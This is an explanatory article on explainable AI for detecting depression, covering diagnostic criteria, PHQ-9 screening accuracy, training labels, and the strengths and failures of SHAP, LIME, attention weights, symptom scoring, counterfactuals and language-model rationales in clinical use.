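# Explainable AI for depression detection: what explanations must do before they can support a diagnosis

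## What does it mean for an AI system to detect depression and explain itself?

Explainable AI for depression detection uses machine-learning models to estimate whether a person is depressed and give some account of what produced the estimate. The models draw on questionnaire answers, social media posts, interview recordings, brain scans, movement data from phones and wristbands, and medical records. They appeal partly because clinicians miss many cases of depression. The US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that advises on preventive care, reported in *Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2023) that 7.8% of American adults had at least one major depressive episode in 2019. It also cited an estimate that clinicians identify only about half of patients with major depression.

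The explanation is meant to let a doctor do more with the estimate than accept or ignore it. How much it can help depends first on what goes into a diagnosis of depression and how much of that the model's data contain.

### The diagnosis

American clinicians diagnose major depressive disorder by the criteria in the DSM-5-TR, the current manual of the American Psychiatric Association, which the clinical reference service UpToDate reprints in *DSM-5-TR diagnostic criteria for a major depressive episode* (2024). The patient must have at least five of nine symptoms within the same two weeks, and they must mark a change from how the person was before. The nine are:

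- depressed mood
- loss of interest or pleasure
- a marked change in weight or appetite
- sleeping too little or too much
- agitation or slowing that other people can see
- fatigue
- feelings of worthlessness or excessive guilt
- trouble thinking, concentrating or deciding
- recurrent thoughts of death or suicide

One of the five symptoms must be depressed mood or loss of interest, and most symptoms count only if they occur nearly every day.

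*Towards automatic text-based estimation of depression through symptom prediction*, a 2023 paper on detecting depression from text, notes that a single diagnostic label covers many combinations of symptoms. There are 227 combinations that satisfy the diagnostic rule, and two patients can both qualify with only one symptom in common. An explanation that fits one depressed patient may therefore look wrong for another.

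Beyond the symptom count, a diagnosis requires that the symptoms cause significant distress or impair the person's work, social life or other important functioning. A drug, another medical condition or a psychotic disorder such as schizophrenia must not account for them. The patient must also never have had a manic or hypomanic episode, because that history generally points to bipolar disorder. This last requirement is hard to check with any tool that works from recent data, because two weeks of low mood can look the same in depression and bipolar disorder, and the evidence that separates them may be years old.

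Some of these conditions cannot be measured. Bereavement or financial ruin can bring sadness, insomnia and weight loss without any disorder, and the criteria leave the clinician to decide, from the person's history and culture, whether a depressive episode is also present. In *Use of the Manual*, the first chapter of the Desk Reference to the Diagnostic Criteria From DSM-5-TR (2022), the Association warns that ticking off symptoms is not enough for a diagnosis. It calls judging impairment inherently difficult and notes that clinicians often need information from relatives or other third parties to do it.

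### Why a positive screen is not a diagnosis

Screening aims only to separate people who need a fuller assessment from those who probably do not. The USPSTF recommends screening all adults for depression, provided that every positive result leads to further assessment to confirm the diagnosis, judge its severity and look for other psychological problems.

The clinical guideline of the US Departments of Veterans Affairs and Defense, *Management of Major Depressive Disorder (MDD)* (2022), shows what that assessment involves. A positive screen is one entry point to its flowchart. The clinician then takes a medical, family and treatment history, checks how well the patient is functioning, asks about suicidal and homicidal thoughts, and rules out other causes such as hypothyroidism, vitamin B12 deficiency, syphilis and chronic pain. The clinician considers whether the patient meets the criteria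 only after completing these steps and dealing with any immediate danger.

Experts disagree about whether screening everyone for depression is worthwhile. The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care, in *Depression in Adults (Update)* (2025), recommends against giving all adults a questionnaire with a cut-off score, because screening seems to have little or no effect on health. This is a strong recommendation, but the Task Force rates the certainty of the evidence as very low. The recommendation does not cover people with a history of depression or those whose clinician already suspects it. The same disagreement applies to an AI detector meant to screen a whole population, however well it explains itself.

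### The PHQ-9

The usual screening tool in primary care is the PHQ-9, a questionnaire with one item for each of the nine symptoms of depression. Respondents rate how often each problem has bothered them over the past two weeks, from "not at all" (0 points) through "several days" (1) and "more than half the days" (2) to "nearly every day" (3), for a total between 0 and 27. *Clinical association between current depressive symptoms and odds ratio product*, a study set in US sleep centres, gives the conventional severity bands, which start at 5 for mild symptoms, 10 for moderate, 15 for moderately severe and 20 for severe. A total of 10 or more usually counts as a positive screen.

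A screening test's sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression* (Negeri, Levis and colleagues, 2021) pooled individual records from 100 studies with 44,503 participants. In the 47 studies that compared the PHQ-9 with a semistructured interview, the kind closest to a clinician's own assessment, sensitivity and specificity were both 85% at a cut-off score of 10. (An earlier, smaller version of the analysis put sensitivity at 88%.) Specificity was 89% among people not already diagnosed or in treatment, the group that screening is meant for.

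The PHQ-9's measured sensitivity depends a good deal on the interview it is compared with. Against fully structured interviews, which lay interviewers read from a script, its sensitivity at the same cut-off was only 64%. Negeri and colleagues attribute this to the scripted interviews, which diagnose depression in many people who don't have it, so the PHQ-9 appears to miss cases. The measured accuracy of any detector, human or machine, likewise depends on the standard used, and a poor standard can make a sound test look inaccurate.

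### One flag in three

Suppose that 1,000 primary-care patients fill in the PHQ-9 and that 8% of them, 80 people, have major depression. With a sensitivity of 85%, the questionnaire flags 68 of the 80 and misses 12. It also wrongly flags 15% of the 920 who are not depressed, which is 138 people. Of the 206 positive screens, 68, or 33%, come from people who have major depression. With the older sensitivity of 88%, the true positives rise to about 70 and the share to about 34%.

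Raising the cut-off produces fewer false positives but more missed cases. The table shows this for the same 1,000 patients, using the accuracy figures from Negeri and colleagues.

| PHQ-9 cut-off | Depressed, flagged | Depressed, missed | Not depressed, flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 78 | 2 | 432 | 15% |
| 8 or more | 74 | 6 | 239 | 24% |
| 10 or more | 68 | 12 | 138 | 33% |
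| 15 or more | 42 | 38 | 37 | 53% |

The 8% prevalence is an assumption, close to the national figure for a whole year. In the primary-care samples that Negeri and colleagues pooled, between 9% and 15% of participants had major depression at the time, depending on the type of interview. At 15%, half of the flags would be right. If prevalence stays at 8% but specificity is 89%, the figure for people not yet diagnosed, about 40% of flags would be right, so in either case a flag would still be far from a diagnosis.

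By the same arithmetic, an AI model that catches 85% of the depressed patients in this group would need a specificity of about 98% for four in five of its flags to be correct. Studies that recruit equal numbers of depressed and healthy volunteers make a detector look more reliable than it would be in the clinic. With 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity, 85% of its flags are correct when half the sample is depressed, but only a third are correct in the clinic in the example.

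Choosing a cut-off in a small sample also makes a test look more accurate than it is. In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) drew 4,000 simulated studies of 100 to 1,000 people from pooled PHQ-9 data and picked the cut-off that worked best in each. The cut-offs varied, and the studies overstated the questionnaire's accuracy, especially the smaller ones. Real studies of depression screening are often small. A review that the team cites found a median of 194 participants, with about 20 cases of depression. Developers also risk overstating a model's accuracy when they tune its threshold on the same people they test it on.

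### What the models learn from

A machine-learning model learns from examples, each labeled with the answer its developers want it to reproduce. For depression, the label may be a clinician's diagnosis, but very often it is a questionnaire score or something less rigorous.

A questionnaire score can differ greatly from a diagnosis. *Patient Health Questionnaire-9 scores do not accurately estimate depression prevalence* (Levis, Benedetti and colleagues, 2020) covered 9,242 people who had both filled in the PHQ-9 and had a semistructured clinical interview. On the questionnaire, 24.6% scored 10 or more, but the interviews found major depression in 12.1%. Someone who has had eight of the problems on "several days" and the ninth on "more than half the days" scores 10, even though no symptom occurs nearly every day. The score also takes no account of impairment or of medical conditions that cause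 similar symptoms. Requiring five items at 2 points or more, including low mood or loss of interest, is closer to the diagnostic manual, but in individual studies the resulting prevalence still differed from the interview figure by 5.6 percentage points on average. A model that learned to reproduce PHQ-9 positives perfectly would also reproduce the questionnaire's errors.

*AI Models for Depressive Disorder Detection and Diagnosis* (Aleagha, Zohari and Chehreghani, 2025) reviews 55 studies published between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 21 used text, 18 used brain recordings or images, 15 combined several kinds of data and one used voice alone. The review classes most of them as "diagnosis", meaning that they estimate a person's present state rather than forecast a future one. This category includes classifiers of Twitter posts, so "diagnosis" is a weaker claim in this literature than in a clinic.

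Models trained on social media posts tend to have the weakest labels. Aleagha and colleagues describe three collections of Reddit posts in which users count as depressed if they reported a diagnosis or took part in a mental health forum. Another team searched Twitter for phrases that psychiatrists had checked, then had annotators keep only the tweets that expressed personal experience of depression. Nobody in these projects examined the people who wrote the posts. A user who mentions an old diagnosis may have recovered, and some users labeled healthy will have depression that no one has noticed.

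In interview datasets, the label is usually a questionnaire score. The best-known dataset, DAIC-WOZ, contains transcripts, audio and facial data from recorded conversations. Its labels come from the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without the item on suicidal thoughts. Models of voice and facial expression often train on these recordings too. Studies of activity, sleep and phone use mostly follow volunteers who fill in a questionnaire from time to time, so these models also learn to predict a score. When the input is a set of questionnaire answers, developers have to make sure the label isn't largely the sum of those same answers.

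Studies that use medical records or brain scans come closer to a diagnosis. Developers who work with records commonly use a diagnosis code as the label, sometimes together with a prescription. The code reflects a clinician's decision, but if clinicians recognise only half of all major depression, the comparison group includes many depressed patients labelled as not depressed. Brain-imaging studies typically compare patients who have a diagnosis with healthy volunteers. That contrast is clearer than the one general practitioners face, because their patients without depression include people who are grieving or exhausted and people with an underactive thyroid.

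### What counts as an explanation

In this field, an *explanation* is information given with a model's output to show why the model produced that output for this patient. It might be a list of the inputs that raised the score, a highlighted passage in a transcript or a paragraph of prose. Whether the patient is depressed, and why, are separate questions.

An *interpretable model* needs little explaining because a person can follow its steps, as with a short scoring rule. Most detectors built on neural networks, including the large language models now common in work on text, are too complicated to follow, so developers add a *post hoc explanation*. A separate method produces this account of what drove the output after the model has run.

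The PHQ-9 is about as interpretable as a tool can be. Anyone can see which answers produced a total of 14, and those answers fully explain the score. Yet two in three of its flags are wrong in the clinic described above. A clinician who knows exactly how a score came about still needs the medical history, the thyroid test and a judgement about impairment to make a diagnosis.

Explanations of less transparent models may also be untrue. *Faithfulness* is how far an explanation reports what the model actually used, and *plausibility* is how convincing it looks to a person. For example, a detector might flag a patient and highlight the sentence "I haven't slept properly in weeks". A psychiatrist would find that plausible, since insomnia is one of the nine symptoms. But if the model responded to how short the patient's answers were, and would have given the same score without that sentence, the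 explanation is unfaithful. A faithful explanation can also be implausible, because the psychiatrist may not see short answers as a reason to suspect depression.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, and it takes two forms. A clinician may follow wrong advice and, among the 1,000 patients, accept some of the 138 false positives as cases of depression. A clinician may also overlook cases the system fails to flag, and send home some of the 12 depressed patients who scored below 10.

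## What kinds of explanation do depression detectors give?

Depression detectors explain their output in five main ways. Some divide the score among the inputs, while others highlight words, score each symptom separately, describe what changes to the input would change the result, or give reasons in prose. All five describe the model, though a clinician can easily mistake them for findings about the patient.

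### Dividing up the score: SHAP and LIME

*Feature attribution* gives each input a share of the model's output. *From Explainability to Action* (Kandala, Moharir and Nayak, 2025) calls two such methods, SHAP and LIME, the standard tools for explaining deep-learning models in mental health screening.

SHAP, short for Shapley Additive Explanations, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The players here are the model's inputs, or features, and the payoff is the gap between the patient's score and the average score. The share of feature $i$ is

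$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all features, and $S$ is any subset that leaves out $i$. $v(S)$ is the model's average output when the features in $S$ have the patient's values and the others take values from a reference group of people. The difference in brackets is how much this average changes when $i$ also takes the patient's value. The fraction weights each difference so that the result is the average change over every order in which the features could be added.

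Suppose a model gives a score from 0 to 100 based on sleep, daytime activity and speech rate. The average score in the reference group is 20, and one patient scores 70. Running the model with each combination of the patient's values gives these averages:

| Patient's own values for | Average score |
|---|---|
| nothing | 20 |
| sleep | 35 |
| activity | 30 |
| speech rate | 25 |
| sleep and activity | 60 |
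| sleep and speech rate | 45 |
| activity and speech rate | 38 |
| all three | 70 |

With three features, the weight is 1/3 when the feature joins first or last and 1/6 for each of the two ways it can join second. The share for sleep is

$$\tfrac13(35-20)+\tfrac16(60-30)+\tfrac16(45-25)+\tfrac13(70-38)=24$$

The same calculation gives 18 for activity and 8 for speech rate. The three shares add up to 50, the difference between 70 and 20. The clinician sees a chart with three bars, the longest for sleep.

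The chart doesn't show how the features combine. Sleep adds 15 points on its own but 32 when it is added after the other features, mainly because poor sleep and low activity together raise this model's score by more than the sum of their separate effects. SHAP combines that interaction with sleep's separate effect in the single figure of 24.

The 24 points are sleep's contribution to the score. They don't measure how much poor sleep contributed to the patient's depression, and they aren't evidence that the patient is depressed. A nurse who sleeps four hours because she works nights would get the same 24 points as a patient with insomnia whose other values matched hers. Longer sleep would lower her score whether or not it changed her mood. The points also depend on the reference group. If she were compared with other night-shift nurses, her sleep might contribute almost nothing to her score.

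LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of a patient's data, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, to the results. Copies closer to the patient's real data count for more in the fit. The weights in the formula are the explanation, and they hold only for cases similar to this patient. Some altered copies may describe people who could not exist, such as someone who sleeps for twelve hours a day and is active for sixteen.

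### SHAP and LIME on activity data

In *Explainable AI for Depression Detection and Severity Classification From Activity Data*, Ahmed, Brahmacharimayum and colleagues (2025) applied both methods to Depresjon, a public dataset of minute-by-minute movement from wrist-worn monitors on patients with mood disorders and a control group. They condensed the recordings into features such as average activity, the time of day when activity stops, and autocorrelation, which measures how closely a person's activity repeats over time. They added age and gender, and generated artificial examples of the rarer class to balance the data.

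Of five types of model, XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, did best. Its accuracy was 84.9% in separating patients from controls and 85.9% in sorting people into normal, mild and moderate groups on a standard depression rating scale.

These figures may be too high. The team preserved the balance between classes in its test splits, but does not report keeping all of one person's data on the same side of a split. If the same people appear in training and testing, a model can do well partly by learning individual habits. Ahmed and colleagues review an earlier activity study by Frogner and colleagues, which tested each participant with a model trained only on other people. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of cases found, was 70% for depression and 30% for severity. The gap between the two studies' results is large, but they used different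 models, so it does not prove that the same people appeared in training and testing.

In the SHAP analysis of patients against controls, the most influential feature was the mean power spectral density, which measures the strength of regular cycles in a person's movement. Average activity and age came next. For a single person, LIME listed conditions on the features, such as autocorrelation between 0.74 and 0.78, each with a colored bar pointing toward or away from depression.

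A clinician would have trouble using either display. Power spectral density is not a symptom, so a clinician can't ask a patient about it. Kandala and colleagues make this complaint about SHAP in general, saying that to a psychiatrist in a 15-minute consultation, the plot is "just more data to interpret". Age and gender are easier to understand but no more helpful. Women have higher rates of depression than men, so a model may reasonably raise a woman's score, but a clinician can't learn anything about her present state from her gender.

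Ahmed and colleagues also ran SHAP on a neural network trained on the same data. Both models relied most on power spectral density to separate patients from controls, but they differed on almost everything else. For severity, XGBoost relied mainly on autocorrelation and age, while the network relied mainly on the time when activity stops, which had almost no influence in XGBoost, and on kurtosis, a measure of how peaked the distribution of activity is. The two models were about equally accurate, at 85.9% and 83.5%.

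Ahmed and colleagues regard these differences as complementary insights. The differences are also a reason for caution, because if a clinic replaced one model with the other, a patient could get the same result for different reasons, although nothing about the patient had changed. Ahmed and colleagues also point out that disturbed daily rhythms may cause depression or result from it, and that SHAP and LIME cannot show which.

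### Attention weights and highlighted text

Depression detectors that analyze text often highlight words as an explanation. The highlights usually show *attention weights*, which are numbers the model computes as it processes a sentence.

*AttentionDep* (Ibrahimov, Anwar and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that sorts social media posts into four levels of depression severity. The model turns each word into a list of 300 numbers, then adjusts the list to reflect the surrounding words, so "tired" after a long lecture gets different numbers from "tired" of living. An attention layer then compares every word with every other and converts the comparisons into weights that add up to one. It replaces each word's list with a weighted average of the lists for the whole post, so words with larger weights have more influence on the later steps.

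The model then repeats the process for pairs of neighboring words, since a phrase like "pretending happy" has a meaning that neither word has alone. The pairs' weights also depend on a network of mental health concepts extracted from Wikipedia. The clinician sees the post with the highest-weighted words and pairs shaded.

Such a model learns its word weights from the severity labels, without clinical guidance on which words matter, so the results can be odd. In *DepressionX* (2025), an earlier model for social media posts, the most heavily weighted words included swear words, slang and sexual references. Depressed users may well use these words more often in their posts, but no diagnostic manual lists them as signs of depression.

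The most heavily weighted words in *Predicting Depression in Screening Interviews from Interactive Multi-Theme Collaboration* (2025) look much more clinical, and include "diagnosed", "depression" and "low mood". But patients who mention a diagnosis of depression have little need for a detector. A model that relies on the word "diagnosed" may do well on research interviews but miss patients whose depression no clinician has recognised.

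Unlike SHAP values, attention weights don't show whether a word pushed the prediction toward or away from depression. A shaded "hopeless" looks the same whether the patient said "I feel hopeless" or "I've never felt hopeless". The weights also come from the middle of the calculation, and later steps can cancel their effect, so researchers have to test separately whether the shaded words influenced the result.

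### Models that score each symptom

Developers can also build a detector from parts that clinicians already know. *HiMA-MDD* (Chen and Peng, 2026) estimates a person's answer to each PHQ-8 item from an interview and then adds up the answers.

A large language model first marks which symptoms each question and answer in the interview might concern. Four "specialists", which are the same model with different instructions, then score the symptoms in their own groups from 0 to 3 and cite the exchanges they used. The model also acts as a reviewer, checking the whole set for unsupported or conflicting scores, and can ask for one round of revision. The program, rather than the model, then adds up the eight scores and applies the usual cut-off of 10.

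Chen and Peng show the record for one participant, number 716. The system scored depressed mood 3 and cited two exchanges, including one where the participant spoke of depression and of having hit rock bottom. It scored feelings of failure 2 and cited three exchanges about guilt, regret and estrangement from family. Both scores matched those from the participant's own questionnaire. A clinician can read the cited exchanges and disagree with one item's score while accepting the rest, which is impossible with a single overall score.

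On the PHQ-8, a 3 means that the problem occurred nearly every day, but the quoted answers contain no count of days. The system justified its 3 by "frequent and strong evidence" of low mood, which describes how often and how strongly the topic came up in the interview rather than on how many days the problem occurred. The specialists can note that information about frequency is missing, but they still have to choose a number.

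On 56 test interviews from E-DAIC, an extended version of DAIC-WOZ, the system's screening result was right 80% of the time, and its total score was off by an average of 4.0 points on a scale of 0 to 24. Chen and Peng then added a correction step, in which a statistical model trained on other interviews adjusts the score for each symptom. This raised accuracy to 84% and cut the average error to 3.4 points. However, the correction runs after the system has completed its record of evidence and leaves that record unchanged, so the explanation of the corrected scores is incomplete. A clinician could see a final score of 1 beside reasons that the system wrote for a 2.

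### A graph of symptoms over an interview

Vyalla, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Psychologically-Grounded Graph Modeling for Interpretable Depression Detection*, also start from symptoms but combine them in a less readable way. Their model, PsyGAT, marks each utterance for eight kinds of content:

- distorted thinking
- hopelessness or helplessness
- negative views of oneself
- stressful events and relationships
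- withdrawal
- fatigue and sleep problems
- rumination and trouble regulating emotion
- coping

The model treats the interview as a graph in which each utterance is a point linked to the next. Each point holds the eight marks and a numerical summary of what the person said, and each link records how the marks changed. A neural network passes information along the links and combines it into one prediction. A clinician can read the marks but not the steps that turn them into a prediction, so Vyalla and colleagues use SHAP to estimate how much each kind of content contributed.

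The DAIC-WOZ training set has only 107 real interviews, 30 of them with depressed participants, so the team added 992 artificial ones. A language model wrote these from descriptions of fictional people with and without depression. The team measured performance by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the depressed and non-depressed groups.

| Model | DAIC-WOZ, 35 interviews | E-DAIC, 56 interviews |
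|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, without special training | 76.3 | 66.3 |
| PsyGAT | 90.0 | 71.4 |

The 90.0 result may be unreliable. Only 12 of the 35 people were depressed, so missing one more would lower the share of cases found by about eight percentage points. The team chose the model's cut-off on a validation set. The official test labels are not public, so the team may have used the same 35 interviews to choose the cut-off and to measure the result. On E-DAIC, the F1 score for depressed participants alone was 52.6.

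Each interview also has one of four "persona" labels, and the persona descriptions include symptom severity. If the labels for real participants reflected severity, they would reveal part of the answer. This cannot explain most of the score, however, because PsyGAT still reached 87.3 on DAIC-WOZ without the labels.

The artificial interviews made a bigger difference. Trained only on the real DAIC-WOZ interviews, the model had an F1 score of about 63 on DAIC-WOZ. With the artificial interviews added, it may therefore have learned in part how a language model portrays depressed people.

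A second module, Causal-PsyGAT, takes an utterance that expresses a symptom and ranks nearby utterances by how likely they are to have prompted it. A clinician might see that a remark about hopelessness followed from one about losing a job. In the results table, the module ranked a correct utterance first in 46% of cases (the paper's text gives 56%), against 32% for GPT-5. It placed a correct utterance in the top five 99% of the time. However, the table's figures match those for a search of three utterances on either side, and with six candidates and one correct answer, random guessing would put the correct one in the top five 83% of the time.

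"Causal" is also too strong a word. The module learned to reproduce annotators' judgements about what prompted a remark, and it also searches utterances that come after the symptom, which cannot have caused it. Vyalla and colleagues train the module after the detector is finished, and it has no effect on the prediction. It describes the conversation but doesn't explain why the detector flagged the patient.

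### Counterfactuals

A *counterfactual explanation* gives the smallest change in the input that would alter the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) set out the idea for automated decisions in general, such as credit scoring. A program searches for an altered input $x'$ that makes this quantity as small as possible:

$$\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

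The first term measures how far the model's output $f(x')$ is from the desired output $y'$. The second measures how far the altered input $x'$ is from the patient's real data $x$, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight.

In the earlier example, suppose that a score of 50 or more counts as a flag. Replacing the patient's sleep value with those of the reference group lowers the average score from 70 to 38. Doing the same for activity lowers it to 45, but for speech rate only to 60. So changing either sleep or activity alone would typically remove the flag, and neither change is more correct than the other. The 2017 paper suggests offering several counterfactuals for this reason.

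*Detecting and explaining postpartum depression in real-time with generative artificial intelligence* (García-Méndez and de Arriba-Pérez, 2025) describes a screening system for new mothers. A chatbot asks about topics such as sleep, guilt, appetite and bonding with the baby, and a language model converts the replies into categories such as "yes", "sometimes" and "no". A classifier then predicts whether the woman has postpartum depression. The chatbot also collects her age. Suppose a counterfactual for one woman turned a confident prediction of depression into a narrow prediction of no depression, partly by changing her age.

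That would usefully tell a clinician that the woman's age helped tip the model's result, but it would be useless as advice about the patient, since nobody can change her age. The narrow margin would also be typical of the method, because a search for the smallest change tends to stop just past the point where the answer flips, so the altered patient is a borderline case rather than a healthy one.

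Developers can forbid a counterfactual from changing certain inputs. *Explainable Counterfactual Reasoning in Depression Medication Selection at Multi-Levels (Personalized and Population)* (2025) is about choosing an antidepressant rather than detecting depression, but it shows how such a restriction works. With the patient's anxiety score held fixed, the program could still switch the recommended class of drug by changing other symptom scores, two of which it raised by two points each. Such limits rule out impossible changes to single items, but few patients may have the resulting combination of symptoms. The survey *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* calls the difficulty of producing realistic counterfactuals the method's main limitation.

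Counterfactuals can also be unstable. *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) described models for which a tiny change in the input led to a completely different counterfactual. It also covered the risk that a counterfactual may no longer hold after developers update the model. The postpartum system learns continuously from new cases, so the changes that would reverse a woman's result might not reverse it a month later.

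Even a stable and realistic counterfactual describes only the model. "The model would not have flagged her if she had slept normally" can be true even if better sleep would not improve her depression.

### Rationales written by language models

A *rationale* is an account of reasons in ordinary prose. The developer gives a language model the transcript and instructions, and the model generates a score and a written justification. The instructions can be strict. In *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* (2025), the prompt instructs the model to give evidence of each symptom within the last two weeks, and to reserve the highest confidence ratings for symptoms the person states directly, with lower ratings for those inferred from context.

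Rationales are the easiest explanations to read, but they are just as readable when the score is wrong. *DepressLLM* (2025) predicts PHQ-9 scores from people's accounts of their lives. For one participant whose actual score was 4, it predicted 19, in the moderately severe range, with the maximum confidence of 1.0. The rationale described a period of isolation, intense self-hatred and days without eating, and concluded that the distress was ongoing.

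That last step is mistaken because the rationale refers to a *history* of severe depression, while the PHQ-9 covers only the past two weeks. The mistake is easy to make, since two psychiatrists who assessed the case also judged the participant to be depressed, though less severely, and the physicians commented that the person's current mood was unclear. The style of the rationale would not alert a clinician to the problem.

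Some systems cite the passages they rely on. *EDA* (Fu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that analyses video recordings in two parallel parts. One searches the transcript for each PHQ-9 symptom and notes whether a passage is about the present or the past, and about the speaker or someone else. The other looks for nine cues in voice and movement, such as long pauses and a lowered head, and records when each one starts and ends. A clinician can check the evidence by reading the quoted passage or replaying the exact seconds of video.

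Fu and colleagues give examples of what this checking can catch. In one recording, a passage that looked like evidence of depression was about the speaker's time in high school. In another, the speaker had lost interest in one game, which is much less than a general loss of interest.

The system's cues matched human annotations 91% of the time, but an accurate cue can still be useless as evidence of depression. In one of the two video collections, the system recorded a lowered head in 93% of depressed speakers and 82% of the others. In the second, it recorded a lowered head in 22% of each group, so a clinician who replayed one of those clips and confirmed that the speaker was looking down would know no more about whether the person was depressed.

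It also matters which evidence decided the result. When the transcript and the behavioral cues point to different answers, the system rereads the transcript. It accepts the new reading only if its confidence is above 0.8, and otherwise uses the answer from the behavioral cues. In all three cases Fu and colleagues present, confidence was 0.8 or lower, so the final answer came from the cues. On one of the video collections, the behavioral cues alone gave the right answer only 69% of the time. A clinician persuaded by the quotations from the transcript would be relying on evidence that hadn't decided the result.

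Kandala and colleagues propose that language models could also translate SHAP or LIME output into a short clinical summary that draws on guidelines and the patient's history. Clinicians would not have to read bar charts, but the translation could introduce errors. For example, SHAP output might show that power spectral density raised a patient's score, and the language model might describe this as a disturbed sleep-wake cycle, an interpretation that the SHAP output does not contain. Kandala and colleagues list hallucination (fluent statements with no basis) and poor faithfulness among the risks of explanations written by language models.

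### The five kinds compared

| Kind | What the clinician sees | Question it answers | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution (SHAP, LIME) | Bars showing each input's share | How much did each input move the score? | The reader takes a share for a cause |
| Attention weights | Shaded words or phrases | Which words had the most weight at one stage of the calculation? | The shading doesn't show whether a word raised or lowered the score |
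| Symptom-level scores | A score for each symptom, and a total | Which symptoms make up the total? | The system scores how often a symptom occurs without evidence of frequency |
| Counterfactual | The patient's data beside an altered version | What is the smallest change that would alter the result? | The change is impossible or unrealistic |
| Rationale | A paragraph of reasons, sometimes with quotations | What case can a language model make for the result? | The reasons are persuasive but the score is wrong, or other evidence decided it |

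## Do clinicians need explanations, and what do they ask of them?

All five kinds of explanation can mislead a clinician, and researchers disagree about whether medical AI needs explanations at all. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications that argue for or against the need and found no consensus and no movement toward either side over time. One side values accuracy above explanation, while the other wants to add explicability to the established principles of medical ethics, such as avoiding harm and respecting patients' autonomy.

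Supporters of explainable AI argue that explanations help clinicians catch a model's errors, answer for decisions based on its output and obtain informed consent. Their case seems stronger in psychiatry, because no blood test or scan can confirm a diagnosis of depression.

### Catching errors without a biological test

*Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry* (McCradden, Hui and Buchman, 2022) compares an explanation in radiology with one in psychiatry. If a model diagnoses a collapsed lung and highlights the patient's shoulder, a doctor sees at once that something is wrong. If a model predicts a high risk of suicide and the explanation is "history of suicidality", nobody can check objectively whether that history contributes to the patient's present state.

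An explanation from a depression detector is better at helping clinicians find false evidence than false conclusions. Suppose a detector flags a patient and gives insomnia as the main reason. The clinician can ask how the patient sleeps, and if the patient says "fine", the clinician has found an error in the data. But if the patient does sleep badly, the clinician still doesn't know whether the cause is depression, pain or night shifts. Depression has no biological test, which gives clinicians more reason to want explanations but also makes those explanations harder to check.

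Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that post hoc methods cannot justify a prediction about an individual. As McCradden and colleagues summarize the argument, no reliable computational test shows whether an explanation is specific to the patient or describes how the model works in general. For example, an explanation that lists "sleep" first might mean that this patient's sleep raised the score, or only that the model relies on sleep for nearly everyone.

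This objection applies less to SHAP, which starts from the patient's own input values, than to a language model's rationale, which may have no connection to the calculation that produced the score.

*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models* adds that readers find it hard not to interpret an explanation as causal. They may then accept a poor model because the explanation matches what they already believe, or dismiss a good one because the explanation looks odd.

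### Is validated accuracy enough?

Ghassemi and colleagues would rather have models tested rigorously, including on patients from other places. The defence of black boxes likewise calls for trust to be based on validation and on impact studies, which measure whether using a model improves decisions.

Supporters of this view often compare models to drugs. Doctors prescribe many antidepressants without fully understanding how they work, because trials show that the drugs help. Critics reply that a drug's effects carry over to new settings better than a model's accuracy does. Blackman and Veerapen cite a model for diabetic eye disease that did better than specialists during development but could not grade many of the images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. They see this as a failure of testing rather than of explanation. A clinician can compare a patient with the people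 in the training data without knowing how the model reached its output, and a sensible-looking explanation doesn't guarantee that a model will work elsewhere.

They are right about that, but validation has limits in depression. In the clinic of 1,000 patients described earlier, a validation study could show that a third of the 206 flags are right, but it couldn't identify which ones. Only a fuller assessment can do that, and an explanation is useful if it improves the assessment. Validation is also only as good as its labels, which for depression are often questionnaire scores.

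An accurate model may also make no difference in practice. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes a system in Copenhagen that listened to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It missed fewer cases than human dispatchers and recognized them sooner, but did not explain its alerts. In a randomized trial, dispatchers who received the alerts did not identify significantly more cardiac arrests than those without them. Hildt thinks the lack of explanation may have contributed, but no study has examined why the dispatchers made so little use of the alerts. Poor training or the system's many false alarms could also be to blame.

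### Accountability and consent

Blackman and Veerapen say that many arguments for explanation confuse using an unexplained model with letting it decide alone. They oppose letting such a model act autonomously, but they compare a clinician consulting one to a clinician consulting a practice guideline, and deny that consulting it is a failure of due diligence.

The distinction works well for depression. If a flag leads only to a full assessment, the clinician can defend the diagnosis by pointing to the symptoms, their duration, the impairment and the alternatives ruled out, without needing to cite the model's output. Explanation matters more when a clinician wants to count the output as evidence, for example when a patient denies feeling low but a model that analyzes her voice flags her.

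McCradden and colleagues imagine a higher-stakes case. A patient comes to a psychiatric emergency department with distressing suicidal thoughts, but a model rates the need for urgent care as low because of an earlier diagnosis of borderline personality disorder. Staff then refer the patient back to outpatient care. McCradden and colleagues call this *testimonial injustice*, giving someone's account less credence than it deserves. A faithful explanation would show the staff that the old diagnosis had lowered the rating, but the explanation would not help if they thought the diagnosis was a good reason to discount what the patient told them.

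On consent, Blackman and Veerapen point out that doctors already diagnose some conditions that have no known cause, and others by ruling out alternatives. Depression is similar, since its criteria list symptoms rather than a mechanism. A patient deciding whether to take an antidepressant needs to know the likely benefits and harms and how sure the clinician is of the diagnosis. Knowing how much weight a classifier gave each word in an interview would add little to that decision.

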